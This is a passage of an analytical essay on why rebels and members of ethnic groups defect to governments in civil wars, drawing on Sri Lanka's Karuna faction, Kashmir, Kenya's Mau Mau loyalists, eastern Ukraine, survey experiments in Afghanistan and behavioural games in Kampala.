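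Staniland built the theory to fit Iraq, so Iraq can't be used to test it. Other things also changed there at about the same time. Shi'a militias were driving Sunnis out of Baghdad, and the United States sent some 30,000 more soldiers in 2007. So Staniland turned to Kashmir and Sri Lanka, where some groups defected and others did not.

Muslim insurgents in Indian-controlled Kashmir rebelled in the late 1980s. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front (JKLF) wanted independence, while Hizbul Mujahideen wanted to join Pakistan and, with Pakistani help, became the strongest group. Staniland's *Organizing Insurgency* found that several Kashmiri groups had substantial Pakistani support but differed widely in how well they controlled their men, depending on the social networks they had grown from.

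Hizbul Mujahideen killed many members of rival groups, and in the mid-1990s some of the victims' comrades defected to the Indian army. The best known were the Ikhwan, led by Kuka Parrey, a former folk singer who won a seat in the state assembly in 1996 and died in an insurgent ambush in 2003. Part of the Muslim Mujahideen, which had split from Hizbul, also changed sides. These men helped India break the insurgency in much of the Kashmir valley, but they killed and extorted with little restraint, and Kashmiris still remember them with fear.

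The same pattern had appeared among Sri Lankan Tamils long before Karuna's revolt. In 1986 the Tigers attacked the Tamil Eelam Liberation Organisation (TELO) and killed its leader and well over a hundred of its members. They then turned on two more groups, the EPRLF and PLOTE. Survivors of all three later worked with the Indian army, which occupied the north and east from 1987 to 1990, or with the Sri Lankan army after it left. The Tigers left a fourth group, EROS, largely alone. It dissolved in 1990, and many of its members joined the Tigers.

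| Group | Were other rebels killing its members? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic Army and 1920 Revolution Brigades (Iraq) | Yes, al-Qaeda in Iraq | Many fighters joined the Americans |
| Ikhwan (Kashmir) | Yes, Hizbul Mujahideen | Joined the Indian army |
| JKLF (Kashmir) | Yes, Hizbul Mujahideen | Declared a ceasefire in 1994 and turned to unarmed politics |
| Hizbul Mujahideen (Kashmir) | Rarely, since it was the strongest | Kept fighting India |
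| TELO, EPRLF and PLOTE (Sri Lanka) | Yes, the Tigers | Worked with the Indian or Sri Lankan army |
| EROS (Sri Lanka) | No | Dissolved, and many members joined the Tigers |
| Karuna's faction (Sri Lanka) | Yes, the Tigers | Worked with the Sri Lankan army |

The main exception is the JKLF, which suffered as much from Hizbul as any other group but did not start fighting for the Indian state. Perhaps it had too few fighters left by 1994 to be of much use to India. It may also have cared too much about independence to fight for a government that ruled it out, in which case ideology mattered more here than the theory allows.

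Staniland concludes that killing among insurgents was the main trigger for defection in both countries. He sees government policy as secondary, mainly helping defectors organise as militias, and finds that deep ideological disagreements mattered surprisingly little. The Muslim Mujahideen illustrate the point about ideology, since they came out of Hizbul and did not strongly disagree with its aims.

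The killings may explain less about why groups defected than they seem to, because insurgents are likely to attack groups they already suspect of dealing with the government. The Tigers may have spared EROS because it was already friendly to them. In that case, a group's leanings would explain both why the Tigers attacked it and why it later defected. Fieldwork like Staniland's can help, because participants can say when they first approached the army, but they tend to remember having had no choice.

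Seymour's findings from Sudan, in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* (2014), also suggest that the theory does not apply everywhere. Seymour argues that in weak states, where little prevents a group from changing sides, factions switch for material gain or to get military help in local struggles. Getting help against a local enemy is close to what Staniland describes, but switching for material gain is not. That motive may be rarer in Sri Lanka and India because a faction there could expect its members to be killed for changing sides.

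### Grievance, ambition or fear?

Karuna said that he acted for the eastern Tamils. His figures on promotion and deaths suggest that they had a real grievance, which helps explain why so many officers followed him at first. But the grievance was years old by 2004, and despite it he had risen through the ranks and taken easterners to die in the Vanni. It doesn't explain why he revolted when he did, the day after he refused to board a helicopter.

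Easterners did not unite behind Karuna. Paduman, the only other eastern member of the central committee, obeyed Prabhakaran's summons, and several of Karuna's senior officers deserted him. According to Outlook India, all the fighters Prabhakaran sent against Karuna came from the east, partly because they knew the ground and partly so that the battle would not look like north against east. The American embassy called the attackers northern, but it seems to have meant the faction they served. If regional feeling had been strong enough to cause the split, Prabhakaran could hardly have trusted easterners to crush Karuna's revolt.

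Ambition accounts for the timing better. Human Rights Watch cites the view that Karuna and Pottu Amman were competing to be second to Prabhakaran, and Mapping Militants reports that Karuna suspected he was about to lose his command. One of the men he denounced at the meeting was the Tigers' head of finance, which suggests he may have expected awkward questions about money. If ambition drove his revolt, it resembles the defections that the researcher Antonio Giustozzi found in Afghanistan, where many rebels went over to the Kabul governments because of feuds and blocked promotions.

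In the Tigers, however, ambition and fear were hard to separate. In most armies, a general who loses a power struggle retires, but after Mahathaya lost one in 1993, Prabhakaran had him killed. Karuna could reasonably have read a summons to the Vanni as a death sentence. He also knew what happened to Tamils who fought the Tigers without a protector, because he had led the attack on the Tamil National Army when the Indian army left in 1990. India had helped the EPRLF raise that force and then left it behind.

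The three explanations are easier to judge if one treats the revolt and the defection as separate events. Ambition and fear of Pottu Amman probably caused the revolt on 3 March, and regional grievance gave Karuna a way to justify it to his officers. The revolt does not fit Staniland's theory, because no Tiger had yet attacked Karuna's force and so fratricide in Staniland's sense had not begun. At that point Karuna wanted recognition and a truce from Colombo. His later defection fits the theory well, because he began working for the army only after the Tigers had scattered his men and started hunting the survivors.

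Jeyaraj describes Karuna as trying to avoid a war on two fronts when he approached Colombo more than a month before the attack. If he had offered to fight the Tigers then, it would be a serious problem for this explanation. His approach is also evidence against Voller's claim that states create defection, at least in this case, because he came unasked and the government hesitated. The Tigers did accuse the army of backing him, although they had an obvious reason to blame an outsider.

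State violence is an even weaker explanation for the revolt. Livia Schubiger's *One for All* argues that government attacks on the civilians rebels claim to represent can make a rebel group more likely to split. But Karuna broke away two years into a ceasefire, when the army was killing fewer Tamil civilians than it had in years. The ceasefire probably contributed more to the split than state violence did, because it let northern leaders inspect his command.

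The case fits one part of the theory badly. By Staniland's reasoning, Karuna should have had little to offer the army, because his force had fallen apart by the time it took him in. But his name and a few dozen survivors were enough. The survivors knew the Tigers' hideouts and informers in the east, and they could recruit again, by force if necessary, because the army gave them a place to do it and didn't care how they found men.

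Government policy also seems to have mattered more here than "secondary" suggests. Fratricide explains why Karuna wanted the army's help, but the government decided whether he got it. Colombo refused to help him in March 2004, and he lost in a few days. He became useful when the government later decided to go back to war. If it had kept to the ceasefire and handed him over, or refused him a safe house, his failed mutiny would not have become a defection.

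### The defectors in court

The state's protection lasted a long time. Pillayan spent five years in custody over the Pararajasingham murder, but in January 2021, when his party was allied with the government, prosecutors dropped the case and a court acquitted him. He later became a state minister. President Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who took office in 2024, has no alliance with him. The Tigers are gone, so no government needs Karuna's or Pillayan's help against them.

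In March 2025 Britain froze the assets of Karuna and three former Sri Lankan military commanders and banned them from the country over abuses during the war. The next month Sri Lankan detectives arrested Pillayan over the December 2006 abduction of Subramaniam Raveendranath, vice chancellor of the Eastern University, who was never seen again. Pillayan went to the Supreme Court to challenge his detention under the Prevention of Terrorism Act, according to Ada Derana's *SC to hear Pillayan’s FR petition challenging arrest on March 18* (2026). In April 2026 a magistrate ordered him to stay in custody over the case, Onlanka's *Pillayan remanded over 2006 Vice Chancellor disappearance* (2026) reported.

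In June, detectives filed further cases over five shootings in Batticaloa district in 2008, which they allege Pillayan planned. He calls all the accusations fake in Tamil Guardian's *Pillayan remanded until 13 July, dismisses allegations as 'false'* (2026). The court extended his detention again in August, as Lanka Newspapers' *Pillayan Remanded Again Over 2008 Batticaloa Killings* (2026) reported. The public security minister has since told Parliament that Pillayan is one of ten suspects detectives have arrested over ten murders between 2006 and 2010, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Pillayan Linked to Ten Murders Including University Vice Chancellor's Killing, Parliament Told* (2026).

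In October 2026, detectives also questioned Karuna for more than four hours about an abduction during the war, according to Jaffna Monitor's *Karuna Amman Questioned for More Than Four Hours in Abduction Inquiry* (2026).

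## Do defectors believe they are betraying their group?

Many defectors keep their ethnic identity and claim that the rebels are the ones harming the group. The Tamil Tigers called Karuna's supporters traitors, while Karuna said he was acting for the eastern Tamils. Akhmad Kadyrov likewise said he changed sides to save the Chechen people.

A defector who says that the rebels are ruining his people is giving a justification, a reason to think that he was right to defect. This may or may not be his motive, the reason he defected. A man who joins a militia for the wages, or to avenge his brother, may also sincerely believe that the rebels are ruining his people. To know whether that belief was his motive, we would have to know whether he would have joined without it.

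If people often defect because they believe they are helping their group, appeals to group loyalty will do little to stop them. Similarly, someone who helped a misaligned AI might believe he was helping humanity.

### Ethnic responsibility in eastern Ukraine

In 2014 Russian-backed separatists seized parts of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and said they were defending its Russian speakers. But Russian speakers fought on both sides. Huseyn Aliyev examined support for the government in *The Logic of Ethnic Responsibility and Progovernment Mobilization in East Ukraine Conflict* (2019). According to Voller's summary, Aliyev argues that defectors may often justify what they do as "ethnic responsibility", believing that they are defending their group's values against insurgents who have abandoned those values.

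This idea could explain defectors who have no one to avenge and little to gain. Kaufmann expected strong ethnic feeling to keep people on their own side, but it could also lead them to defect. When separatists shell a town in the name of Russians, a man who cares deeply about being Russian may be angrier than a neighbour who doesn't.

Ethnic defection is hard to identify in Ukraine, however. Some scholars deny that the Donbas war was ethnic, because Russian speakers fought on both sides. A Russian speaker who has always thought of himself as Ukrainian is not a defector under Kalyvas's definition, since he is fighting for the nation he identifies with. Only people who identified as Russian and still fought the separatists would count.

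Russian citizens who fight for Kyiv are a clearer example of people opposing those who claim to act for their nation, although since 2022 they have been fighting in a war between countries. In *The Enemy Within*, Peterson (2025) puts their number at around 3,000 between 2014 and 2019, and at least three times that by 2024. Even 9,000 would be only about six in every 100,000 Russians. Political persecution at home later forced most of the earlier fighters to move to Ukraine permanently. Few of them would probably have accepted that for a soldier's pay, though some may not have expected it.

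What fighters say after enlisting is weak evidence of why they enlisted. By the time a researcher interviews him, a volunteer has heard his commanders' reasons many times and may have lost friends. He probably wants the researcher to think well of him. The direction of the bias depends on which side people came to admire. A man whose neighbours honour him for volunteering has reason to talk about duty rather than wages, while a man whose side is in disgrace has reason to say he was forced. Interviews are therefore better evidence of which justifications people find acceptable than of which ones came before the choice.

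### The Kikuyu loyalists

Letters written during a war don't rely on later memory, though their writers may still want to look good. *The Enemy Within* (Branch 2007) uses such letters to study Africans who opposed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya. The rebels fought British colonial rule and the loss of land to European settlers. Most were Kikuyu or came from the neighbouring Embu and Meru peoples. The British used the term "loyalists" for Africans from the same communities who sided with the government.

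According to the National Army Museum, defeating the revolt took 10,000 soldiers, 20,000 police and 25,000 Kikuyu members of the Home Guard, the main loyalist militia, which made up about 45 percent of the total. Official figures list 11,500 Mau Mau fighters, 1,800 loyalists and 32 settlers among the dead. Historians think many more Africans died. David Anderson estimates close to 20,000, and Caroline Elkins thinks the total could be in the tens or even hundreds of thousands. Most of the dead in the official count came from the central highlands and were killed by others from the same area.

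Perhaps as many as 90 percent of the local population had sworn an oath to support Mau Mau, though Mau Mau forced many of them to. If that figure is roughly right, many loyalists must have taken the oath too.

Older histories tended to portray loyalists as a few rich Christians. Branch disagrees, citing an analysis of one Home Guard unit whose members were mostly poorly educated peasant farmers aged 26 to 40. In a review on MR Online of Branch's later book, *Defeating Mau Mau, Creating Kenya* (2009), Martin Shanguhyia accepts that the loyalists were diverse. But he points out that Branch conducted 11 of his 14 interviews in Meru, although the book covers all of the central highlands.

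Loyalists' motives varied as much as their backgrounds. Kariuki Kiruma joined the Home Guard after Mau Mau killed his brother. Elisha Munene Mweya, a local politician, disliked the language and leadership of militants who had come from Nairobi. Some veterans of the Second World War had seen what British forces could do and thought the rebels had no chance. The authorities conscripted many others, including up to 30 percent of the Home Guard in Kangema, a division of Fort Hall district.

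Few people joined the Home Guard for money in its early years, because it was unpaid. In December 1953 the government announced better rations, exemption from a special tax and help with school fees. Even then the benefits were worth only 15 shillings a month to a full-time guard, while a labourer in a Fort Hall work gang could in theory earn 30. Mau Mau supporters in Nyeri taunted the guards for working for nothing.

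More people became loyalists during 1954 and 1955, as the army gained the upper hand and the government gave loyalists jobs, trading licences and control over the redistribution of land. Branch thinks most Kikuyu, Embu and Meru supported both sides at one time or another, and some supported both at once.

### What a good Kikuyu owed his people

Mau Mau promised *ithaka na wiathi*, which people usually translate as "land and freedom". Branch prefers "self-mastery through land". A man achieved self-mastery by working his own land and running a prosperous household. This allowed him to marry, employ others and eventually become an elder. It also gave him the right to speak on public matters, which a poor man had little standing to do, because the Kikuyu took wealth earned through work as evidence of virtue.

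In return, wealthy men were supposed to let landless members of their clan farm some of the clan's land, so that these clients could work their way to self-mastery too. By the late 1930s this arrangement had broken down. Settlers had taken land, the population was growing, and many senior men evicted their tenants to farm the land for profit. Chiefs also forced people to work for the colonial government. The rebels therefore had good reason to say that the elders had betrayed their people first.

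Loyalists judged the rebels by the same idea of virtue. They described them as lazy young men who stole what they would not work for, and compared them to hyenas. Each side called the other uncircumcised boys, meaning that they were not adults. Loyalists also complained that mission schools were being burned, 67 of them in Embu alone in the year from June 1953. Before the war, the political activists from whom Mau Mau emerged had praised education as the way to end slavery.

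The loyalist Francis Gatheru wrote in a letter to a newspaper in November 1954 that most people had taken the oath voluntarily because Mau Mau promised them land and freedom. By the time he wrote, the rebels were losing, and tens of thousands of their real or supposed sympathisers were in detention. If people were getting the opposite of what Mau Mau had promised, he asked, "shouldn't we do the contrary of what we promised?"

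Gatheru wanted what the rebels wanted and had changed his mind about how to get it. Some loyalists said they expected independence. B. M. Njeru, who worked at a detention camp, wrote that the government would grant real self-government once Kenyans were ready. Home Guards who agreed with Njeru were still defectors under Kalyvas's definition, since they fought other Kikuyu on behalf of a government that was suppressing the nationalist revolt. But Njeru would have said that the rebels were delaying independence.

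### When identification shifts

Other defectors do come to think of themselves differently. Nicholas Sambanis and Moses Shayo set out a model of how this can happen in *Social Identification and Ethnic Conflict* (2013). In a simple form, the utility of a person who identifies with a particular group is:

U = π + γS − βd²

Here π is his material payoff, such as income and safety. S is the group's status, or how it compares with other groups in wealth, power or prestige. The perceived distance, d, is how different he feels from the group's typical member. It depends partly on which traits he is paying attention to, so a war over religion can make two people who share a language feel further apart. The weights γ and β measure how much he cares about status and distance. He identifies with whichever group gives him the highest total.

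Suppose an Embu man can identify either with the wider Kikuyu community, which includes the Embu and Meru, or only with the Embu. In this invented example, γ is 1 and β is 2. Before the war, the wider community has a status of 10 and he feels a distance of 1 from it. The Embu have a status of 7 and he feels no distance from them. By late 1954, detentions and defeats have cut the wider community's status to 6. He has also begun to picture its typical member as a fighter in the forest, so his distance from it has risen to 2.

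| | Wider Kikuyu community | Embu only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 5 + 10 − 2 × 1² = 13 | 5 + 7 − 0 = 12 |
| Late 1954 | 3 + 6 − 2 × 2² = 1 | 3 + 7 − 0 = 10 |

He identifies with the wider community before the war and with the Embu by late 1954. Either the fall in status or the rise in distance alone would have changed the result. His material payoff falls from 5 to 3, but it is the same in both columns, so it does not affect which group he identifies with.

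Which group he identifies with can change his decision. Suppose joining the Home Guard would gain him 2 points in rations and tax relief, but he thinks the wider community would lose 3 points of status and the Embu would lose none. While he identifies with the wider community, joining leaves him 1 point worse off, so he refuses. Once he identifies only with the Embu, joining leaves him 2 points better off, so he joins. He changes his mind because he no longer cares about the wider community's loss, even though the government's offer is the same.

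Sambanis and Shayo mainly wanted to explain why people identify with their ethnic group or with the whole nation. In their model, fighting can lower the nation's status and draw attention to ethnic differences, which leads more people to identify ethnically and makes further fighting more likely. The same country could therefore settle into peace with a shared national identity or into conflict with separate ethnic ones.

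Something like the Embu example did happen. According to the review on MR Online, Branch's book describes sections of the Embu and Meru who defined themselves as non-Kikuyu during the war, both to distance themselves from Mau Mau and to escape the government's harsh treatment of the Kikuyu. The second motive makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a man who tells a soldier that he is Embu to avoid arrest may not have changed how he thinks of himself.

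Shanguhyia also objects to counting the Embu and Meru as Kikuyu, because colonial officials had grouped the three largely for administrative convenience. If he is right, an Embu Home Guard who fought Kikuyu rebels was not fighting his own ethnic group.

The model can also describe Gatheru without assuming that his identification shifted. He may have cared about the same community throughout, but thought in 1952 that helping Mau Mau would raise the community's status and in 1954 that helping would lower it. Concern for that status would then explain both his support for the rebels and his change of sides. Aliyev's idea of ethnic responsibility fits this version better, because it assumes that the defector still cares about the group.

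### Which came first?

A justification might cause the choice to defect, follow it, or serve only to persuade others. Branch leaves this open for the loyalists' letters, which he says may have been self-justification, public pleas for understanding, or a rigorous examination of the writers' own motives.

The best evidence that conviction can cause defection comes from people who opposed Mau Mau when doing so was dangerous and gained them little. Some Christians refused the oath for religious reasons at the start of the war, when the security forces could not protect them, and Mau Mau killed some of them for it. About 1,250 loyalists died in the first two years. Not all of them chose that risk, since Mau Mau targeted some chiefs and headmen because of their jobs. The Christians also acted mainly out of faith, so their deaths are weaker evidence that people defect out of a sense of duty to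 their ethnic group.

The timing of the later defections suggests that many defectors justified their choice only after making it, or at least after the war had turned against Mau Mau. In April 1954 British forces sealed off Nairobi and screened about 50,000 Kikuyu, Embu and Meru, detaining 24,100 and sending another 6,150 back to Central Province. People publicly condemned Mau Mau more often as loyalists became safer and better rewarded, and many of these people had once sympathised with the rebels. These former sympathisers had presumably valued land and hard work all along, so those values alone cannot explain why they changed sides in 1954.

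But a rebel defeat could also lead someone to sincerely change his mind. Gatheru's argument depended on Mau Mau failing to achieve what it promised, and he could hardly have made it while the rebels seemed to be winning. An outside observer couldn't tell him apart from a man who changed sides for safety and found a respectable reason afterwards.

Kangema's conscripts would make a better test. An official wrote that they had become "so thoroughly implicated" with the government that they could not realistically leave. If they later came to believe that Mau Mau had betrayed the Kikuyu, that belief cannot have caused them to enlist. It could plausibly have arisen in the way psychologists describe, in which people dislike acting against their beliefs and can ease the discomfort by changing them. Branch does not report what the conscripts came to think, so this remains a guess.

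The letters were partly meant to persuade. The government had founded the district newspapers that printed them, and it used the letters as propaganda. Anyone who hoped for a trading licence also had a reason to write a letter. Branch still considers them valuable because real, identifiable people wrote them, and because they are more complex than the official propaganda and echo the language of pre-war pamphlets. This is a good reason to think that the arguments came from Kikuyu society rather than from British officials. It is less helpful for judging whether the writers were sincere, since a writer who wanted to win over Kikuyu readers would have used that language whether he meant it or not.

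Some loyalists clearly did not mean what they said in public. In 1953, Home Guards in Kiambu sheltered Mau Mau fighters who were planning to attack a different Home Guard unit, and others in Embu joined an attack on a lorry to free Mau Mau prisoners. Branch says such secret help became less common as the war went on.

Some evidence that loyalists were sincere comes from the rebel side. In June 1954 a captured Mau Mau fighter told the police that many people who had taken the oath now saw loyalism "as a better way of achieving the objects of Mau Mau". They expected the government to give them land for their services. The prisoner was not trying to win over newspaper readers or defend his own choice, though he may have told his interrogators what they wanted to hear. His account also suggests why it is hard to separate the loyalists' motives from their justifications. The Kikuyu saw land earned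 through work as evidence of virtue, so a loyalist could want a farm for himself and sincerely believe that getting one made him a better Kikuyu.

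## How much does shared ethnicity still hold people back?

Most Kikuyu never joined the Home Guard, and most Algerian Muslims never became harkis. But counting defectors can't show whether the others held back out of loyalty, fear of the rebels, or a wish to be left alone. Researchers in Afghanistan and Uganda tried to separate such reasons with experiments that gave people the same question or task and changed only the identity of the other party.

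### How Pashtun villagers judged two armies

The Taliban are mostly Pashtuns, members of Afghanistan's largest ethnic group. From 2001 to 2014 they fought the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a coalition led by the United States and its NATO allies. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Lyall, Blair and Imai asked whether Pashtun villagers judged harm by the Taliban the same way as harm by ISAF.

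The researchers could not just ask villagers which side they supported, because a man who praised the wrong side could have been killed for it. In an earlier version of the article, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) report that about three other people were present at the average interview. The survey company also had to negotiate access to villages with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders.

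The researchers used an indirect method called an endorsement experiment. Interviewers described a proposal to reform Afghanistan's prisons and asked each man how strongly he agreed with it, on a five-point scale. One randomly chosen group heard only the proposal. Interviewers also told a second group that the Taliban had made the proposal, and a third group that "foreign forces" had made it.

As a made-up example, suppose average agreement with a proposal is 3.5 out of 5 when nobody endorses it, 3.4 when the Taliban do and 2.9 when foreign forces (ISAF) do. The Taliban's endorsement lowers agreement by 0.1 points and ISAF's lowers it by 0.6, so the villagers like ISAF less. A single answer doesn't reveal whom a villager supports, because a man who rejects the Taliban's prison plan may simply dislike the plan. Researchers can see the effect of an endorsement only by comparing the groups.

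The method needs policies that both sides have actually endorsed, or people won't take the questions seriously. The researchers found four: prison reform, direct elections to district councils, reform of the election commission and a stronger anti-corruption office.

In January and February 2011, interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces. Nearly nine in ten of those approached took part. The work was dangerous. A roadside bomb wounded one district manager in Uruzgan the day after he sent his last completed questionnaires to Kabul.

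Of these men, 37 percent said that ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33 percent said the Taliban had. Men harmed by ISAF supported it much less than other men did and supported the Taliban more. Men harmed by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less, and their support for ISAF was barely higher. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) concluded that the Taliban could not harm civilians without consequences, but had far more latitude than ISAF.

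Their explanation is that people judge the same act differently depending on who did it. They blame the circumstances when a member of their own group does harm, but the person's character when an outsider does. A Pashtun whose cousin dies from a Taliban bomb might reason that the Taliban were aiming at foreign soldiers, who should not have been on the road. The United Nations attributed at least 80 percent of civilian casualties since 2008 to the Taliban, yet the villagers reported being harmed by ISAF slightly more often than by the Taliban. Part of the gap arises because the survey counted damaged property as well as deaths and injuries, but Lyall and colleagues think that villagers also blamed ISAF for some of the Taliban's bombs.

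These judgments could change. ISAF sometimes made a one-time payment, typically about $2,500, to people it had harmed. These payments seem to have reversed much, but not all, of the loss of support. The evidence comes from a small group because ISAF paid haphazardly, and it may have paid the people most likely to forgive it.

The main result has a similar weakness. The researchers assigned the endorsements at random, but not the violence. ISAF had reason to raid villages that helped the Taliban, so the harm some men suffered may have been a result of their sympathies rather than a cause. The researchers accounted for several other influences on support, such as who controlled the district and how much aid it had received, but could not rule this out entirely.

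The survey also compared the Taliban with foreigners, most of them non-Muslims who did not speak the language. A Pashtun angry with the Taliban might have turned to the Afghan army or a local militia, and these questions would not have shown that. So the result is good evidence that people forgive their own side more readily than they forgive a foreign army, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a neighbouring ethnic group.

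### Who does the asking

*Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, by Lyall, Shiraito and Imai, used another survey, from late 2011, to compare Afghan ethnic groups directly. It studied Guardians of Peace, a campaign that encouraged Afghans to report insurgents and unauthorised militias. People could phone a hotline or walk into a nearby base, and they were paid for useful tips. Most villagers already knew about the campaign because it advertised on television, radio and billboards and in comic books.

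The sample was 2,700 men in 100 villages, all Pashtuns or Tajiks, the two largest ethnic groups. All the men heard the same questions about the campaign, but the official endorsing it varied at random among an ISAF spokesman, a Pashtun police officer and a Tajik police officer. The interviewers asked the men whether they would call the hotline, whether they believed calls would stay anonymous, whether they would stop at a police post to report something suspicious, and how likely they thought Taliban retaliation was.

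Most men did not want to take part, whoever was asking. The median Pashtun would not participate, and the median Tajik thought it unlikely that he would. But Tajiks were at least three times as likely as Pashtuns to be certain they would help. Since the Taliban are mostly Pashtun, this gap is consistent with people disliking informing on their own group. Tajiks had also suffered under Taliban rule in the 1990s and tended to support the government more, which could also explain the gap.

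The randomized part of the experiment, which varied who endorsed the campaign, is easier to interpret. Tajiks were much more willing to help when the endorser was a Tajik officer than when he was a Pashtun. Among Tajiks who had suffered harm, Lyall and colleagues estimated that about 20 percent would inform if the endorser was Tajik, compared with only about 5 percent if he was Pashtun. Pashtuns also preferred a Pashtun officer, but only modestly. Both groups were least willing to help when ISAF endorsed the campaign.

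However, the Tajiks in the experiment were mostly deciding whom to trust with information about Pashtun insurgents, so shared ethnicity affected whom they would work with, but helping would not have meant betraying other Tajiks. Pashtuns were slightly more willing to inform on a mostly Pashtun insurgency when the officer was Pashtun. A government can therefore use ethnic trust to recruit informers from the rebels' own group, as long as the recruiter also belongs to it. Moscow benefited from this when it let Kadyrov approach rebel commanders he had fought beside.

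The researchers think shared ethnicity matters partly because it helps people judge promises. A villager who calls a hotline could be killed if the officer reveals his name. If the officer belongs to his ethnic group, the villager may know the officer's family, or know someone who does, and can more easily imagine what would happen to the officer for breaking his word. An officer from another group or another country offers fewer of these assurances.

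Several other explanations had little support. Willingness to inform did not depend on whether a village had received a development grant. Poorer men were, if anything, less interested in informing, and 70 percent of the poorest Pashtuns refused outright when the endorser was a Tajik. Men harmed by the Taliban were no more willing to inform than anyone else. Harm from ISAF did not clearly change how much either group preferred officers of its own ethnicity, so that preference does not seem to have come only from being hurt by outsiders.

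Men in Taliban-controlled villages expected more retaliation, but they were no less willing to inform than men elsewhere. This fits poorly with Kalyvas's expectation that people will inform where the army can protect them. Perhaps an anonymous call seemed safe enough, since about seven in ten respondents had a mobile phone. Or perhaps men who said they would call would not have done so, since the survey measured only stated willingness, whereas Kalyvas was explaining actual behavior.

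Evidence of what Afghans did seems to conflict with the finding about revenge. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues used declassified military records and found that when insurgents harmed civilians, civilians gave the security forces more intelligence. The two findings can both be true, because intelligence comes from a small minority. The average villager might forgive his own side while a few of his neighbours inform on it. If Taliban violence led one victim in a hundred to call the security forces, a survey of this size would probably miss the change, but the forces receiving the calls would notice it.

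### Affection or fear? The Kampala games

People might refuse to work against their own group because they care about its members or because they expect its members to punish them. These motives are hard to separate in wartime. *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues, 2007) separated them with a series of games in Kampala, Uganda. The researchers wanted to know why ethnically mixed neighbourhoods often struggle to organise services such as security patrols and rubbish collection.

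The researchers recruited 300 people at random from a poor and ethnically mixed part of the city. The players met many partners, some from their own ethnic group and some from others, and the researchers did not tell them that the study was about ethnicity. In several games, players saw their partners only as pictures on a laptop screen. This made ethnicity hard to judge, and players who later tried to guess it were right only about half the time. The researchers therefore also analysed the results by whether players probably thought their partner was a coethnic.

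In the dictator game, a player received 1,000 Ugandan shillings, about 60 US cents and roughly a day's income at the time. He could keep the money or share it with two strangers whose pictures he saw. The strangers could not see him, and the researcher stood behind a screen while the player put money into envelopes. No one could punish him for his choice, so giving more to coethnics would have been a sign of affection. Players kept 540 shillings on average and gave coethnics no more than anyone else. A version that forced most players to choose between the two strangers had the same result.

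The researchers then let the strangers see the giver. Most people's behaviour changed little. The exceptions were the players the researchers called selfish, the roughly 40 percent who had always kept a coin for themselves in the version that forced a choice. These players had not favoured coethnics when the strangers couldn't see them, but now they gave coethnics between 23 and 52 shillings more than they gave others, depending on how the researchers defined a shared group.

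| Game | What the players had to do | What happened with coethnics |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, giver hidden | Share money with two strangers | No favouritism |
| Dictator game, giver visible | The same, but the strangers could see who was giving | Selfish players gave coethnics more |
| Puzzle | Solve a jigsaw by talking across a screen | 48 percent succeeded, against 38 percent of mixed pairs, a gap that could be chance |
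| Finding a stranger | Track down a person from a photo, a name and a district | 43 percent succeeded, against 28 percent for other targets |
| Prisoners' dilemma | Keep 1,000 shillings or put it into a shared project | Players were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute |

The search for strangers suggests why people might fear their own group more. If a man cheats a coethnic, the victim or the victim's friends have a better chance of tracking him down. Coethnics' advantage in this game was only marginally significant, but it fits what several successful searchers said about how they found their targets.

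In the prisoners' dilemma, the project added 50 percent to whatever the two players contributed and split the total equally. If both contributed, each ended up with 1,500 shillings. If only one did, he got 750 and the other got 1,750. So each player did better by keeping his money, whatever the other did. Selfish players were 29 percentage points more likely to contribute when their partner was a coethnic.

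The researchers then added a third player, an enforcer, who could watch the other two and pay 500 shillings to wipe out either player's earnings. Enforcers punished about a third of the players who kept their money. The less selfish enforcers punished 58 percent of such players when all three people were coethnics, and 35 percent otherwise. Players seemed to expect punishment, since contributions rose when an enforcer was present.

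The researchers expected the enforcer to have the most effect on coethnics, but once there was an enforcer, coethnics contributed no more than anyone else. Perhaps an enforcer who could punish anybody made ethnic punishment unnecessary. The researchers also admit that players may have favoured coethnics for other reasons, such as expecting something in return. Fear of punishment fits the results of the games as a whole better than affection does, but the games don't prove that it was the cause.

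Political scientists call this kind of discipline in-group policing. James Fearon and David Laitin used the idea in 1996 to explain how ethnic groups keep the peace by punishing their own members for wronging outsiders. A group at war can use the same networks to punish members for helping outsiders. The Kurdish nationalists did this when they burned militiamen's property in 1970, and the Tamil Tigers did it when they hunted Karuna's men.

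If restraint comes mainly from such punishment, an army can remove it by taking control of a village and protecting the people who work for it. This would help explain why control matters so much in Kalyvas's account. It would also explain why Afghans preferred officers of their own group, since those officers would be the most likely to keep their secret. Ethnic loyalty should then restrain secret help less than open help, because neighbours can see a militiaman's uniform but may never find out who informed.

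*Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, a summary of the Kampala project by one of its funders, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, concludes hopefully that favouritism may be easier to change than deep hatred if it rests on expectations about who will return a favour. But an occupying army can also change those expectations for worse purposes.

The games are limited as evidence about war. The players were strangers in a peaceful city, and someone who would not give a coethnic an extra 30 shillings might still refuse to help kill him. Affection for coethnics might also grow when an enemy threatens the whole group. Testing this requires looking at people whose group faced destruction.

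### When the enemy means to destroy the group

The Iraqi, Nazi and Myanmar governments all got help from members of groups they were destroying, even though Kaufmann's prediction that people will stay on their own group's side should hold best when an enemy is trying to kill or expel the whole group.

Helping the enemy is evidence of disloyalty only if the person knew what he was helping to do and could have refused. He is coerced if he or his family would be killed for refusing, and deceived if he doesn't know what the enemy will do with his help. Someone can be deceived first and coerced later, if he joins willingly and learns the truth only when it is too dangerous to leave.

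### Kurdish militiamen in the Anfal

Between February and September 1988, Iraq's government carried out the Anfal, eight military offensives against the Kurdish countryside. In *Genocide in Iraq* (1993), Human Rights Watch estimated that the offensives killed at least 50,000 people and possibly as many as 100,000, many of them women and children. Soldiers destroyed the villages and took the villagers to holding camps. They drove most of the men, and in some areas whole families, to remote places and shot them.

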